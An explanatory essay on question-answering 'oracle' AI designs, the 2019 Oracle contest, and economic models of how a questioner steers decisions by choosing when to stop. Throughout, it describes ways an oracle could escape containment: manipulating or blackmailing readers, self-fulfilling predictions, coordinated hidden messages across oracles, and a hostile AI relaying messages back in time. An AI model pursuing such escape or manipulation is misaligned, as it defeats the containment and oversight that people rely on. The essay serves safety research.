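# Who chooses the questions put to a question-answering AI, and why the choice matters for safety

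## What the person asking the questions controls

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. Anything that follows from an answer happens because a person read it and acted on it. The idea appeals to people who worry that a very capable AI might pursue goals its makers never intended, since a system that can only answer questions seems easier to contain than one that can act. But a great deal then depends on who chooses the questions, because the same oracle may design medicines for one person and poisons for the next.

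### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was apparently the first to suggest building a question-answering AI, or oracle, according to *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. By December 2005, Michael Wilson, a subscriber to SL4, an early mailing list about superhuman AI, had described an oracle as Bostrom's preferred option. In *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom (2005) replied that "preferred" might be too strong, but defended the approach. The goal of answering a question within simple limits seemed to him easier to specify than the goal of remaking the world as humanity would ideally want it, the ambitious alternative then under discussion. His sample instruction to the machine was to find the most accurate answer it could in five seconds, using certain circuits and certain sources of information, and to print the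 result on ten pages.

In the main academic treatment, *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) explained that the danger remains even if the box around the machine is perfect, because a sufficiently skilled oracle could use its answers to trick, bribe or blackmail people into giving it more control. They proposed one oracle that answers as if nobody will ever read the answer, and another that can choose only from a short list of permitted answers.

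Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses the oracle alongside two other kinds of AI. In the summary by Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, a "genie" carries out a command and waits for the next one, while a "sovereign" acts on its own in pursuit of long-range objectives. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) also uses "oracle" for any component that a larger system queries for one kind of task, such as a program that does algebra. As a reader complained on LessWrong's *Oracle* page, the term was already used in computability theory for a black box that instantly solves some given problem.

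*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to the 2012 paper, gives an early argument for oracles. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build a different "safe" autonomous AI, because each would put its own values into it, but they could all agree on a safe oracle, which stays in its box and answers accurately. This simplifies the engineer's task, but the oracle's use still depends on the values of the person who decides what to ask.

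### Asking, judging and acting

The role of an oracle's "operator" or "user" includes at least three jobs, though people who write about oracles often treat it as one. Suppose a health agency consults an oracle about candidate compounds for treating a disease. Someone asks the question, someone judges the answer, perhaps by testing the compound in a laboratory, and someone acts on it by ordering a factory to make the drug. A single official could do all three jobs, or three departments could share them.

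The distinction came up when the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, asked readers of the forum LessWrong for suggestions in a thread titled *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* (2012). One commenter replied that this was a bad question. The commenter wrote that the AI and its users form one system, whose safety depends on the machine's design, goals, background knowledge and containment, on the questions, and on what people do with the answers. Because these interact, a question that is safe in one arrangement may be unsafe in another.

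*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests giving the oracle only questions that people could eventually solve themselves, then exhaustively checking a sample of its answers. The checkers should draw the sample at random after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that can deduce which questions are tests may answer those differently. This gives a fair estimate of whether the answers are true, but it doesn't protect against a bad question. A correct recipe for spreading a disease would pass any test of accuracy, and only the person deciding whether to act on it could then prevent the harm.

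### Four parts of choosing a question

The asking can be divided further, and designers need not give all of it to the same party.

The *topic* is the part of the world that the answers will be about, such as a particular disease or a company's accounts. A person can type every question and still not control the topic. In the LessWrong thread, somebody proposed asking the oracle which questions its users ought to ask, given their own values. Users who follow that advice let the oracle choose the topic.

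Within a topic, someone has to pick the next question. A question policy is the rule, written or habitual, for choosing it based on what is known so far. The simplest policy is a fixed question list, chosen before any answer comes in. In adaptive questioning, each question depends on earlier answers, as when a doctor hears "yes, at night" and asks about sleep. A question that an answer prompts is a follow-up question.

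The *permitted form of the answer* affects safety. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true, with a lot of freedom over phrasing, may choose a phrasing that makes the prediction fulfil itself. Narrower forms leave less room for this. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers restricting the oracle to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", and notes that richer answers give the oracle more opportunity to pass on a hidden message but spare people some follow-up questions.

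Finally, the person asking the questions controls the *stopping decision*, the choice to stop asking and act on what is known. If an agency keeps asking about side effects until it hears a reassuring answer, and then stops, its conclusion depends in large part on when it chose to stop.

A person can control any of these parts. So can a rule fixed in advance, such as a questionnaire or a ten-question limit, or an opposing AI whose task is to expose errors in the answers. The answering model can also control them itself, as research agents do when they write their own search queries. Control can also be divided, as when a person names the topic, the model picks each next question, and a budget ends the session.

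Letting a model both ask and answer the questions has an obvious hazard, because a system that earns credit for good answers does better with easy questions. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took this incentive to a deliberately absurd extreme. He imagined a naively built oracle, with the goal of answering questions, that fills the universe with tiny users asking tiny questions that are quick and easy to answer.

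### How much room the choice gives

Suppose a person asks an oracle a fixed list of ten questions and accepts only yes or no as answers. A transcript is the complete record of questions and answers. Each answer has two possibilities, so the oracle can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different transcripts.

Less obviously, that number stays the same when the person adapts each question to the earlier answers. The person's policy is then a branching tree. The first question is always the same, and each yes or no leads to a different next question, so there are two candidates for the second question, four for the third and 512 for the tenth. The whole tree can hold 1,023 different questions. But each string of ten answers traces exactly one path through it, because the earlier answers settle what the person asks next. There are 1,024 such strings, so there are at most 1,024 transcripts. The oracle does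 gain some influence over the questions, since a false "no" at the start closes off half the tree, but it can only reach paths that the person's policy contains.

Statisticians use the same count for a different purpose. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied analysts who run one test after another on the same data. They observed that if k bits are enough to describe all the results so far, at most 2ᵏ different histories can feed into the next step, however the analyst adapts. In *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations*, Kontorovich, Sadigurschi and Stemmer (2022) extended this approach, which they call transcript compression, to data whose observations depend on one another. The count also applies when the questioner sometimes tosses a coin. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*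 (2025) treats such a questioner as a random mixture of predictable ones. For any given run of coin tosses, which the oracle does not control, it still has 1,024 transcripts to choose from.

The person could instead set only the opening question and let the model pick each later one from a menu of eight. Each pick conveys three bits, since 2³ = 8, so the model's nine picks convey 27 bits. That is nearly three times the ten bits conveyed by its ten yes-or-no answers. The total is 37 bits, or 2³⁷ (about 137 billion) possible transcripts. A person who chose every question by their own policy would have to ask 37 yes-or-no questions for the model to be able to convey as much.

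The ceiling for n questions is aⁿ × mⁿ⁻¹, where a is the number of permitted answers to each question and m is the number of options on the menu for every question after the first. The table applies this formula to ten questions.

| Who picks questions 2 to 10 | Permitted answers | Bits | Possible transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person's policy | yes, no | 10 | 1,024 |
| A person's policy | yes, no, undetermined | about 15.8 | 59,049 |
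| The model, from 8 options | yes, no | 37 | about 137 billion |
| The model, from 1,024 options | yes, no | 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Adding "undetermined" to the permitted answers weakens the protection only slightly by comparison. A model that writes its questions freely can choose from far more than 1,024 questions, so restricting the answers to yes or no provides hardly any protection if people also read the questions.

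The count bounds how many different messages the oracle can send, but estimating harm also requires some idea of how often a message is harmful. Dwork and colleagues multiply the number of histories by the chance that any single one goes wrong. If we do the same for transcripts and assume, purely for illustration, that each has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, the expected number of dangerous transcripts is about 0.001 among 1,024 and about 137,000 among 137 billion. In the larger set, an oracle looking for a dangerous transcript would need only one of those 137,000. Nobody knows the true rate, but it surely depends on the subject of the questions, so eight harmless questions about crystal structures are a safer menu than two about nerve agents.

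A low count of possible outputs can also make an oracle seem safer than it is. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume pessimistically that at least one of the outputs open to an unrestricted oracle would lead to its release, and that the oracle will choose such an output. A short list therefore helps only if it excludes every output of that kind. Messages that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. In their example, people trust any message of up to five bits but want the answer to a question with 1,024 possible answers, so they get five bits from each of two oracles. Unless someone can verify the first half before requesting the second, the two halves may form a dangerous message. Even a single bit can do damage when the stakes are high. If the health agency asks only whether a vaccine is safe for infants, a false "yes" is one of the two possible transcripts.

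### The human questioner's own failings

Keeping every part of the choice with a person is not a safe default either. In 2005 Bostrom expected that those who could put questions to an oracle would be very powerful, and said that the right to ask would have to be limited so that no terrorist could ask for the best way to destroy the world. Wilson thought that making an oracle available even to experts was hopelessly naive, because some fool would soon ask it how to build an AI to serve personal goals. Bostrom's answer was that choosing the right askers is hard, but so is making sure that the right people build the first powerful AI of any kind. That is a fair defence of oracles against the alternatives, but it doesn't solve the problem of who should be allowed to ask.

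In ordinary science, honest and careful people also go wrong by choosing each question in light of the last answer, even when nothing in the data is designed to mislead them. Kontorovich and colleagues describe an analyst who tests a hypothesis, finds it false, uses that result to think of another, and tests it on the same data. The guarantees of classical statistics then no longer hold, because they assume that the hypotheses were fixed before anyone gathered the data. Kontorovich and colleagues count this habit among the main explanations for false discoveries in published research. Dwork and colleagues recall a simulation by the statistician David Freedman in which selecting the variables that looked significant, then fitting a model to them using the same data, made strong relationships appear where none existed.

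People are also slow. Grace points out that human oversight could become a bottleneck, and that systems that wait for a person may lose out to systems that don't. Yudkowsky asked why an oracle would need human questioners if it knows what they should ask. He saw this as a problem for the whole proposal, because a machine that reliably knew what people should ask would already need the grasp of human values that oracles were meant to do without. But he treats the choice of questions as something people must either keep or give away completely. A person can let a model propose the next question while still controlling the topic, the form of the answer and the decision to stop. So the practical question is which of these parts people can hand over, to whom, and how much protection they lose with each.

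## Oracles that may be asked only prepared questions

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two designs, the counterfactual oracle and the low-bandwidth oracle, that let people choose the questions but tightly limit what they can ask. Before asking a question, people must decide how to score the answer, and for the low-bandwidth oracle they must also list every answer it may give. With these limits, the designs should stay safe even if the oracle is far more intelligent than its users and would do anything to escape.

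### The escape problem as a formal model

The model is a small Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent whose actions move it between states. It begins just after a person asks a question. The oracle picks one output from the set {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}. Most outputs end the process, but e gets the oracle released, which brings it more reward than any other output could, so an intelligent oracle picks e.

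Armstrong and O'Rourke treat the oracle as arbitrarily intelligent because nobody knows how capable future systems will be or how easily an answer could manipulate people. A design that works in the hardest case should also work in easier ones. They also make two favourable assumptions: the box has no leaks apart from the answers, and the oracle cannot corrupt the machinery that scores it. Under these assumptions, the counterfactual oracle gains nothing from e, and the low-bandwidth oracle cannot choose it.

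### The counterfactual oracle

If people always switched the oracle off before reading its answer, it would gain nothing by manipulating them or by telling the truth, so its answers would be useless. The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem with a random event called an erasure.

Most of the time no erasure happens. The oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and people read its answer only after that. Occasionally an erasure happens, and nobody reads the answer. Instead, an automated system stores it, waits for the true value to appear in a source chosen in advance, and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was.

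The reward is R = I_E × S(F, o), where F is the quantity people asked about, o is the oracle's answer, and I_E equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which the oracle gets the best average score by reporting its true expectation of F. A common choice is −(F − o)². Let p be the probability of an erasure, and let m and v be the mean and variance of F in the worlds where one happens. The oracle's expected reward is then

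−p × [v + (o − m)²].

When an answer is erased, nobody reads it, so the oracle's choice of answer cannot change m or v. Its best option is to set o = m. The probability of erasure, p, does not affect which answer is best, so erasures can be rare and people can read nearly every answer.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) by drawing the causes and effects as a graph. In an ordinary question-answering system, arrows run from the answer to the state of the world and from there to the reward, so the system has both a reason and a way to influence the world. A counterfactual oracle has no reason to do so when people read its answer, because its reward is then fixed at zero. When the reward depends on the answer, nobody reads it, so the oracle has no way to influence the world through it. The graph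 assumes a perfectly rational agent that reasons only about what its answer causes, and some of the later objections concern systems that aren't like this.

### Answers that make themselves true

Besides escape, the design also deals with self-fulfilling predictions. Everitt and colleagues point out that if a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and bankrupt it. A system rewarded for accuracy then has a reason to make such predictions.

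Armstrong and O'Rourke built a toy version in which a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. The profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the prediction. Publishing a prediction changed the actual profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. The network learned only from episodes in which its prediction was erased before anyone saw it. Its error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the published ones, because it was still predicting what profits would be if nobody saw the prediction.

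The same formula shows what an ordinary oracle would do if it were rewarded for the accuracy of predictions that people read. For the company that would have earned 6, it would predict 10.5, the number that comes true once people read it, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That oracle would have a perfect record, but its prediction would raise the company's profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle instead predicts 6, the profit if nobody saw the prediction, which becomes wrong once people read it. Its users have to work out for themselves how their reaction will change the profit. The later Scientist AI proposal also uses counterfactual questions.

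A machine must be able to score the answer without human judgement. For example, people can ask whether a medical treatment will work only if somebody will actually test the treatment after the answer is erased. They can ask several questions in one episode by adding up the scores. But after an erasure, they must not ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might foresee this and describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, instead of the world they wanted to know about, in which nobody reads either answer.

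### The low-bandwidth oracle

The other design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to answers from a list written in advance. In the extreme case the list contains only "yes" and "no", and Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either word would get the oracle released. For more general questions, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allowing only shorter messages. Nobody has a method for estimating this length, so for answers longer than a few words, the safety of the list depends on the judgement of whoever wrote it.

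The list and the reward together convey the question. If L lists companies and the reward depends on how their shares rank at the end of the week, the oracle can infer that people want to know which share will do best. The reward for a company ranked r is (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies, so the best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

An oracle's answer can become true because people read it and act on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", which means that the best answer would be the same if the oracle had given no answer. A question about next month's earthquakes easily meets this condition, but a question about which small company's shares will rise most may fail it badly, because naming any company could lead many people to buy its shares.

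An oracle that can only pick from a list of harmless phrases can also do harm, because it still chooses which action people take. The commenter cousin_it gave an example in response to *Contest* (Armstrong, 2019), which invited suggestions for oracle questions. In the example, an oracle picks from a list of possible actions and earns a reward for good consequences. Suppose a hostile AI is about to appear, and would give the oracle its maximum reward if it took over. If one action on the list would stop that AI, the oracle has a reason to recommend a different one.

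### One question per episode

Both designs are episodic. The oracle runs once and receives its reward by the end of the episode, so it has no incentive to influence anything afterward. Without this rule, an oracle could give a series of answers that are each harmless but together lead to its release, or use one answer to get an easier question next time.

The drawback, as Armstrong admitted, is that people can no longer ask whatever they like and "can't have long discussions to clarify terms". The questioner has to foresee any ambiguity and remove it before the episode begins. If they miss one, they have to wait for the episode to finish before trying again.

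Armstrong's main example shows how much preparation this takes. A funder wants to know which of a million AI safety projects would perform best. The funder asks the low-bandwidth oracle to name a team, A, then picks another team, B, at random and pays for both. After a year, the funder judges their work and rewards the oracle if A did better.

With the counterfactual oracle, the funder first commits that, if an erasure happens, it will choose two teams at random, pay both for a year and compare them. The funder then asks which team would most consistently beat a randomly chosen rival. If there is no erasure, the funder reads the team's name and can act on it at once.

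Both versions turn a vague question ("who is good?") into a comparison that somebody will carry out, and both have weaknesses. Choosing one name from a list of a million conveys about 20 bits, far more than the single bit in a yes-or-no answer. The low-bandwidth funder also knows which team the oracle picked, and may judge that team more favorably. One entrant to the *Contest* proposed a remedy for a similar problem with experiments. The oracle ranks all the experiments, a program selects three at random, and people carry out those three and have experts judge them before anyone sees the oracle's ranking.

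The counterfactual version avoids that bias but almost never tests the oracle's answer. Each episode takes a year, and the answer can be tested only in the rare episodes with an erasure. Even then, the chance that the named team is one of the two picked from a million is 1 in 500,000. A perfectly rational oracle would still try to name the best team, but anyone training a real system on such results would wait a very long time for useful feedback.

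### The 2019 contest

Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that would get useful information out of either oracle without adding risk. The best question for each design would win $350, and he set aside $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. Entries were due by 31 August 2019, and entrants had to state which oracle they had in mind. After seeing some early attempts, he added rules to the *Contest* requiring entrants to fix the length of the episode, explain how to calculate the outcome by its end, and justify any use of several oracles on the same problem.

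Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* Wei Dai won the counterfactual prize for a group of entries. Armstrong thought the best ideas for this design had the oracle report what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. In one of Wei Dai's entries, the oracle predicts the best posts from a future period on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research. After an erasure, a program compares the predicted posts with the ones readers actually voted to the top. When there is no erasure, researchers get to read their own future work early. Another participant, Chris Leong, asked what would happen if an AI had written some of those future posts to manipulate people, and Wei Dai suggested using a private forum inside a research team instead.

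Wei Dai and William_S shared the low-bandwidth prize. Wei Dai proposed asking the oracle where to look for evidence of a serious crime and rewarding it according to what a search turns up. William_S proposed that people list possible lines of criticism of a plan for building safe AI. The oracle picks one line from the list, and people pick another at random. People then spend equal time on both and reward the oracle if its choice proves more useful. This applies the safety-team method to a comparison that takes less time and effort.

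Many other entries failed because they were ordinary questions. In a reminder shortly before the deadline, Armstrong said that some entrants had clearly misunderstood the designs. One person submitted a dozen questions, such as which global risk is neglected and which direction in AI safety is best. Armstrong replied that the low-bandwidth oracle could not answer any of them without a list of answers, and that unrestricted answers from the counterfactual oracle would be highly dangerous. Somebody else proposed asking "What is good?", and another participant pointed out that scoring the answer would first require a definition of good.

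Several people wanted the oracle to suggest the questions. One argued that it should provide an ordered list of them, because people don't know what information it has. Armstrong again objected on practical grounds. The low-bandwidth oracle needs a list of options, and nobody can reward the counterfactual oracle for a list of questions that nobody sees.

An entrant could meet that objection by having people write 16 candidate questions, letting the low-bandwidth oracle choose one, and comparing the results with those of a question chosen at random. The oracle's choice would then convey only four bits. But romeostevensit, who won $25 for a survey of the issues around oracles, raised a further problem in the *Contest* discussion. An oracle that recommends the next question influences the next episode, which the episodic rule is meant to prevent. Making the oracle choose from a list of 16 would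 reduce that influence but not eliminate it.

### A predicted committee that asks for more

Wei Dai's entry "Superintelligent Agents" leaves far more of the choice of questions to the oracle. People ask the counterfactual oracle to predict what a committee of humans would recommend doing next, and then follow the predicted recommendation, which may be to ask the oracle another question. The committee could ask what would happen after each of many different actions, and finally ask what the committee itself would recommend if it knew all the predicted consequences. After an erasure, people actually carry out the action or meet as the committee and decide, so the automated system has a real outcome against which to score the prediction.

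Here, real people choose only the opening question. Each later question, and the decision to stop, comes from a prediction of what the committee would do. If the predictions are good, the committee's judgement still governs the whole process, and the process runs faster than any real committee could work. But a systematic error in the predictions would affect both the questions and the answers, and the system could act before any real person noticed. Wei Dai saw the main difference between this entry and a similar one by cousin_it as being that, in cousin_it's version, a real person reads the oracle's message before anything happens.

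In that similar entry, people promise that if the oracle's answer is erased, they will wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle has to predict that message. Cousin_it immediately warned against extending the idea into a "bucket brigade", in which next week's message passes on a message from the week after, and so on. If a hostile AI eventually arises in the world where the oracles stay silent, it can write the messages, and the chain will carry them back to people who would otherwise have had years to prevent it. Armstrong awarded $150 for this warning, the largest of the secondary prizes.

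The danger comes from overlapping predictions, so it applies to any set of powerful counterfactual oracles, including ones that belong to different people. Cousin_it first thought that avoiding it would take worldwide coordination. The discussion then led to a simpler rule of using no oracles for N days after an erasure of an oracle that looks N days ahead. This breaks the chain, but a hostile AI that arises within a single oracle's range could still send a message back one step. Wei Dai added that such an AI would have to spend resources in its own world to gain control of a different world. An agent that cares only about what its actions cause would not do this.

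### Do nested subquestions create new incentives?

The participant evhub proposed using a counterfactual oracle for iterated amplification, a training scheme in which a person answers hard questions with a model's help on smaller ones. When the oracle's answer to a question Q is hidden, a human answers Q and may consult the oracle, M, on subquestions. An automated system then computes the loss d(H(Q|M), M(Q)), which is the distance between the human's answer, H(Q|M), and the oracle's hidden answer, M(Q).

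Suppose the question is whether a drug will pass its trial, and the subquestion is whether it harms the liver. Wei Dai asked whether the oracle might slant its answer about the liver to make the human's verdict on the drug easier to predict. For instance, a frightening answer would make a verdict of "no" almost certain.

Paul Christiano replied that each answer earns a reward only for its own question, so the oracle would gain nothing on the liver question by slanting it. On this view, nesting adds no new problem, because an oracle that cared about its other scores could already use its first answer in a plain series of questions to get an easier second question.

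Wei Dai, who had raised the worry tentatively, called this a reasonable objection but said the timing differed. In a series, the first question has already been answered when the oracle sees the second. In a nested arrangement, the oracle sees the main question before the human has asked the subquestions that will shape the verdict, so even an oracle that cares only about the main question would benefit from controlling the answers to the subquestions. Because its own answer is hidden, it would have to influence the other oracles through their predictions of what it will do, which is roughly what Wei Dai called "simulation warfare". Christiano answered that once such tricks are possible, an oracle that has not yet seen its question could use them on the oracles before it. Wei Dai accepted that, but held that if every oracle looks at its question first and cares only about that question, the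 series is safe and the nested version is not.

Wei Dai's distinction holds as an argument about incentives, but it is narrow, since it depends on a strange form of influence that nobody in the exchange showed to be feasible. Christiano's more important objection was to the method, because showing that manipulation earns no reward does not show that training will produce a system that avoids it. He wanted arguments about which models training would select. Evhub agreed that the proposal gave no guarantee on this point, and thought most systems trained this way would care about more than their erased answers.

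Another participant in the *Contest* discussion described a failure that doesn't require simulation warfare. The oracle could answer every question with a convincing argument that the reader should repeat that same argument. The human would read it in reply to a subquestion and repeat it as the answer to the main question, which would then match the oracle's hidden answer perfectly. This can happen even if each copy of the oracle is selfish about its own question, because if the other copies answer this way, its best answer is to do the same. The result is a self-fulfilling prophecy, which the design was meant to prevent. The prophecy would no longer sustain itself if the questions always ended in small ones that the human must answer unaided, since the oracle would have to predict those answers honestly, and its answers to the larger questions could then become honest too. Evhub's version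 doesn't guarantee this, because it lets the human consult the oracle on any question except the one at hand.

Evhub's first repair was to reward the oracle only when all the subquestions are erased too, so that no human ever reads a slanted answer. If each erasure has an independent chance of 1 in 100, a question with three subquestions would earn a reward once in 100 million attempts. Wei Dai noted that people would also have to do all the work in those worlds themselves. If each question has three subquestions, and this continues for ten levels, that means more than 88,000 questions. Evhub also tried subtracting the average loss on the other questions, so that the oracles would have no common interest, but then conceded that this would have no effect under the usual training method, because the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the answer being trained. Armstrong awarded $50 to evhub's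 idea and another $50 to Christiano's criticism of it.

### A long answer, one bit at a time

A patient user can get around a narrow answer format even if the oracle isn't scheming. The LessWrong commenter spenser n imagined a user who tells a yes-or-no oracle to think of a program for taking over the world, then asks whether the first bit is a 1, then the second, and so on until the program is complete. A one-kilobyte program would take 8,192 questions, or less than six days at one question a minute.

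The contest entrant sandfort proposed doing something similar on purpose. People run many low-bandwidth oracles one after another, each with a small chance of erasure, and join their answers into a long piece of advice, such as instructions for a better computer processor. If an erasure happens, they build a processor from the advice so far and score it. Sandfort expected the result to be much safer than an equally long answer from one oracle. That depends on the oracles not coordinating, and Armstrong and O'Rourke warned of such coordination when they split a ten-bit answer between two oracles.

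Their rule would stop spenser n's user, because it allows a series of small questions only if people can check each answer before asking the next, and nobody can check the first bit of an unfinished program. Slow episodes would also help. If each answer took a week to score, getting the same kilobyte would take about 157 years. But the yes-or-no format doesn't enforce either restriction, so someone has to refuse the second question until the first answer has passed its check, and stop the user from running thousands of oracles at once.

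## Influence from deciding when to stop asking

The oracle designs protect people from false or manipulative answers, but whoever decides when to stop asking can steer the decision that follows, even if every answer is honest and everyone hears it. Economists showed this for committees, newspapers and courts. Brocas and Carrillo set out the basic model in *A Theory of Influence* (2005) and published a version of it as *Influence through ignorance* (2007).

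### A leader who can only continue or stop

In the model, a leader decides whether to collect another piece of evidence, and a decision-maker then chooses an action that affects them both. Evidence costs the leader nothing and arrives without delay. Each piece becomes public at once, so the two always hold the same belief. For example, the chair of a hiring committee can ask for one more reference letter or call a vote. Brocas and Carrillo also mention a president who chooses the date of an election and a newspaper that decides whether to keep its reporters in a foreign country.

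The world is in one of two states, A or B, and both people start with the same probability p that it is A. Each piece of evidence is a signal, a′ or b′, which matches the true state with probability θ, a number between 1/2 and 1. A signal is therefore an honest report that can still mislead, like a good reference for a candidate who turns out badly. After n more a′ signals than b′ signals, the probability of A is

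μ(n) = pθⁿ / [pθⁿ + (1 − p)(1 − θ)ⁿ].

Only the difference n matters, because an a′ and a b′ cancel each other out.

The decision-maker has three options. Action a is worth 1/α in state A and nothing in state B. Action b is worth 1/β in state B and nothing in state A. A compromise, o, is worth 1 in either state. The best choice is a once the probability of A reaches α, b if it falls below 1 − β, and o in between. The leader gets x from a, a smaller amount y from o, and nothing from b, whichever state is true.

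To find the leader's best strategy, Brocas and Carrillo calculate the chance, q, that the belief reaches some upper level H before it reaches a lower level L. Rational people can't expect new evidence to shift their belief in a particular direction, because they would then have reason to shift it already. So the average of the two possible final beliefs must equal the starting belief, p = qH + (1 − q)L, which gives

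q = (p − L) / (H − L).

The accuracy of the signals doesn't appear in this formula. More accurate signals bring the belief to one of the two levels sooner, but don't change the chance of reaching H first.

The leader should stop as soon as the belief reaches α, because the decision-maker will then choose a, and more evidence could only change that choice. If the belief falls to 1 − β first, the leader can either stop and accept the compromise or keep going in the hope of a. Stopping is better if y/x is greater than (1 − β)/α.

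Suppose a committee starts out 50% sure of a candidate. It will offer a permanent job if it becomes 80% sure, a temporary job between 40% and 80%, and nothing below 40%. The critical ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A chair who values the temporary job at 60% of the permanent one will stop asking questions at either 40% or 80%, so the candidate has a 25% chance of the permanent job and otherwise gets the temporary one. A chair who values the temporary job at only 30% of the permanent one will keep asking even if the committee's confidence falls to 40%. This raises the chance of a permanent job to 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, but the candidate otherwise gets nothing.

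The cautious chair's questions leave the committee's expected payoff at 1. The gambling chair's questions raise it to 1.25, but the committee would get 1.46 if it saw all the evidence.

### How a 30% chance becomes 60%

The effect is easiest to see with only two actions, such as hiring or rejecting a candidate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the candidate is good. The committee wants to be right as often as possible, so it hires anyone who is at least 50% likely to be good. The chair wants the candidate hired whether or not the candidate is good. The chair questions referees one at a time, and the whole committee hears every answer.

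The committee would reject the candidate at 30%, so the chair loses nothing by asking questions. The chair calls a vote if the belief reaches 50% and keeps asking if it falls, since a rejection at 5% is no worse for the chair than one at 30%. Setting H = 0.5 and letting L shrink towards zero gives a success rate of 0.3/0.5 = 60%.

Counting candidates gives the same result. Of 100 such candidates, 30 are good and 70 are bad. The chair gives up only when the committee is virtually certain that a candidate is bad, which almost never happens with a good one, so the committee hires all 30 good candidates. But it is only 50% sure that each person it hires is good, so half of its hires are bad. It therefore hires 30 bad candidates and rejects the other 40, judging 30 + 40 = 70 of the 100 correctly.

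The committee would also have judged 70 candidates correctly if it had rejected everyone without asking any questions. With all the evidence, it would have hired only the 30 good candidates and been right every time. So the chair doubles the hiring rate from 30% to 60%, and the committee gains nothing from the answers, even though all of them were honest.

Knowing what the chair wants doesn't help the committee. The chair has seen only what everyone else has seen, so the decision to stop gives no further information about the candidate, and 50% is still the correct belief. Refusing to listen wouldn't help either, because the committee would still be right only 70% of the time.

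The exact figure of 60% depends on a small-step approximation. Brocas and Carrillo treat n as continuous, so the belief can land exactly on 50%, but real answers move it in jumps. Suppose a good candidate gets a favourable answer 60% of the time and a bad candidate gets one 40% of the time. Each favourable answer then multiplies the odds, which start at 3 to 7, by 1.5. A net lead of two favourable answers brings the belief to 49.1%, and a lead of three brings it to 59.1%. The chair has to stop at 59.1% instead of 50%, and so succeeds 0.3/0.591 = 51% of the time.

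With very weak answers (θ = 0.51), the chair can stop asking when the belief reaches 50.8%, and succeeds 59% of the time. With strong answers (θ = 0.9), a single favourable answer raises the belief to 79%. In this case the chair succeeds only 38% of the time, and the committee is right 92% of the time. A committee can therefore protect itself to some extent by insisting on questions whose answers give strong evidence.

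### When the questioner designs the whole investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the best-known example of this kind of influence. A prosecutor and a judge both think there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and the judge will convict if that chance is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses which forensic tests to run and what to ask the witnesses, and must by law report the full result. The prosecutor's best design returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 of every 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty and 30 are innocent.

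The prosecutor and the chair get the same result in different ways. The prosecutor needs only one test, but has to be able to build one that is wrong about a precisely chosen share of innocent people, and has to commit to it before seeing the answer. The chair decides after each answer whether to ask again, which requires neither that skill nor a commitment in advance.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's method also covers cases with more than two states. They show that a designer can produce any set of beliefs whose average equals the starting belief. They find the best result by plotting the designer's payoff against the belief and, in effect, stretching a string over the top of the graph. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 below a belief of 0.5 and 1 at 0.5 or above, so the string rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5. Its height at the starting belief of 0.3 is 0.6,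 which is the prosecutor's best average payoff.

With two states, designing the investigation adds nothing to choosing when to stop if the steps are small and evidence is free. *Best Garbling is No Garbling* (Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2025) cites a proof by Morris and Strack that stopping alone can then produce any distribution of beliefs. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) likewise found that a company that decides when to stop its research gets the prosecutor's result as the costs of research and delay approach zero. Design does help when the answers are coarse, and the prosecutor still gets 60% in the case where the chair gets 51%.

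Someone who controls the stopping point might also want to blur the evidence. Urgun and Whitmeyer studied a sender who can do both and who loses more the longer the delay. As long as the public never learns faster than it would from watching the evidence arrive, the sender does best by showing everything and choosing only when to stop. In this ordinary case, a rule requiring full transparency would not hurt the sender. Blurring can work better if the sender may save up evidence, reduce it to a one-bit summary and release that quickly before a deadline.

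### Fixing the number of questions

Brocas and Carrillo assume that the leader and the decision-maker cannot agree in advance on how much evidence to collect. If they could, the leader's power to stop would disappear. If the committee requires exactly 101 questions, each with the 60% and 40% rates of favourable answers described above, it hires about 30% of candidates and is right about 98% of the time. Requiring fewer questions also removes the chair's power, but gives the committee less evidence. With 11 questions, it hires 23% of candidates and is right 79% of the time.

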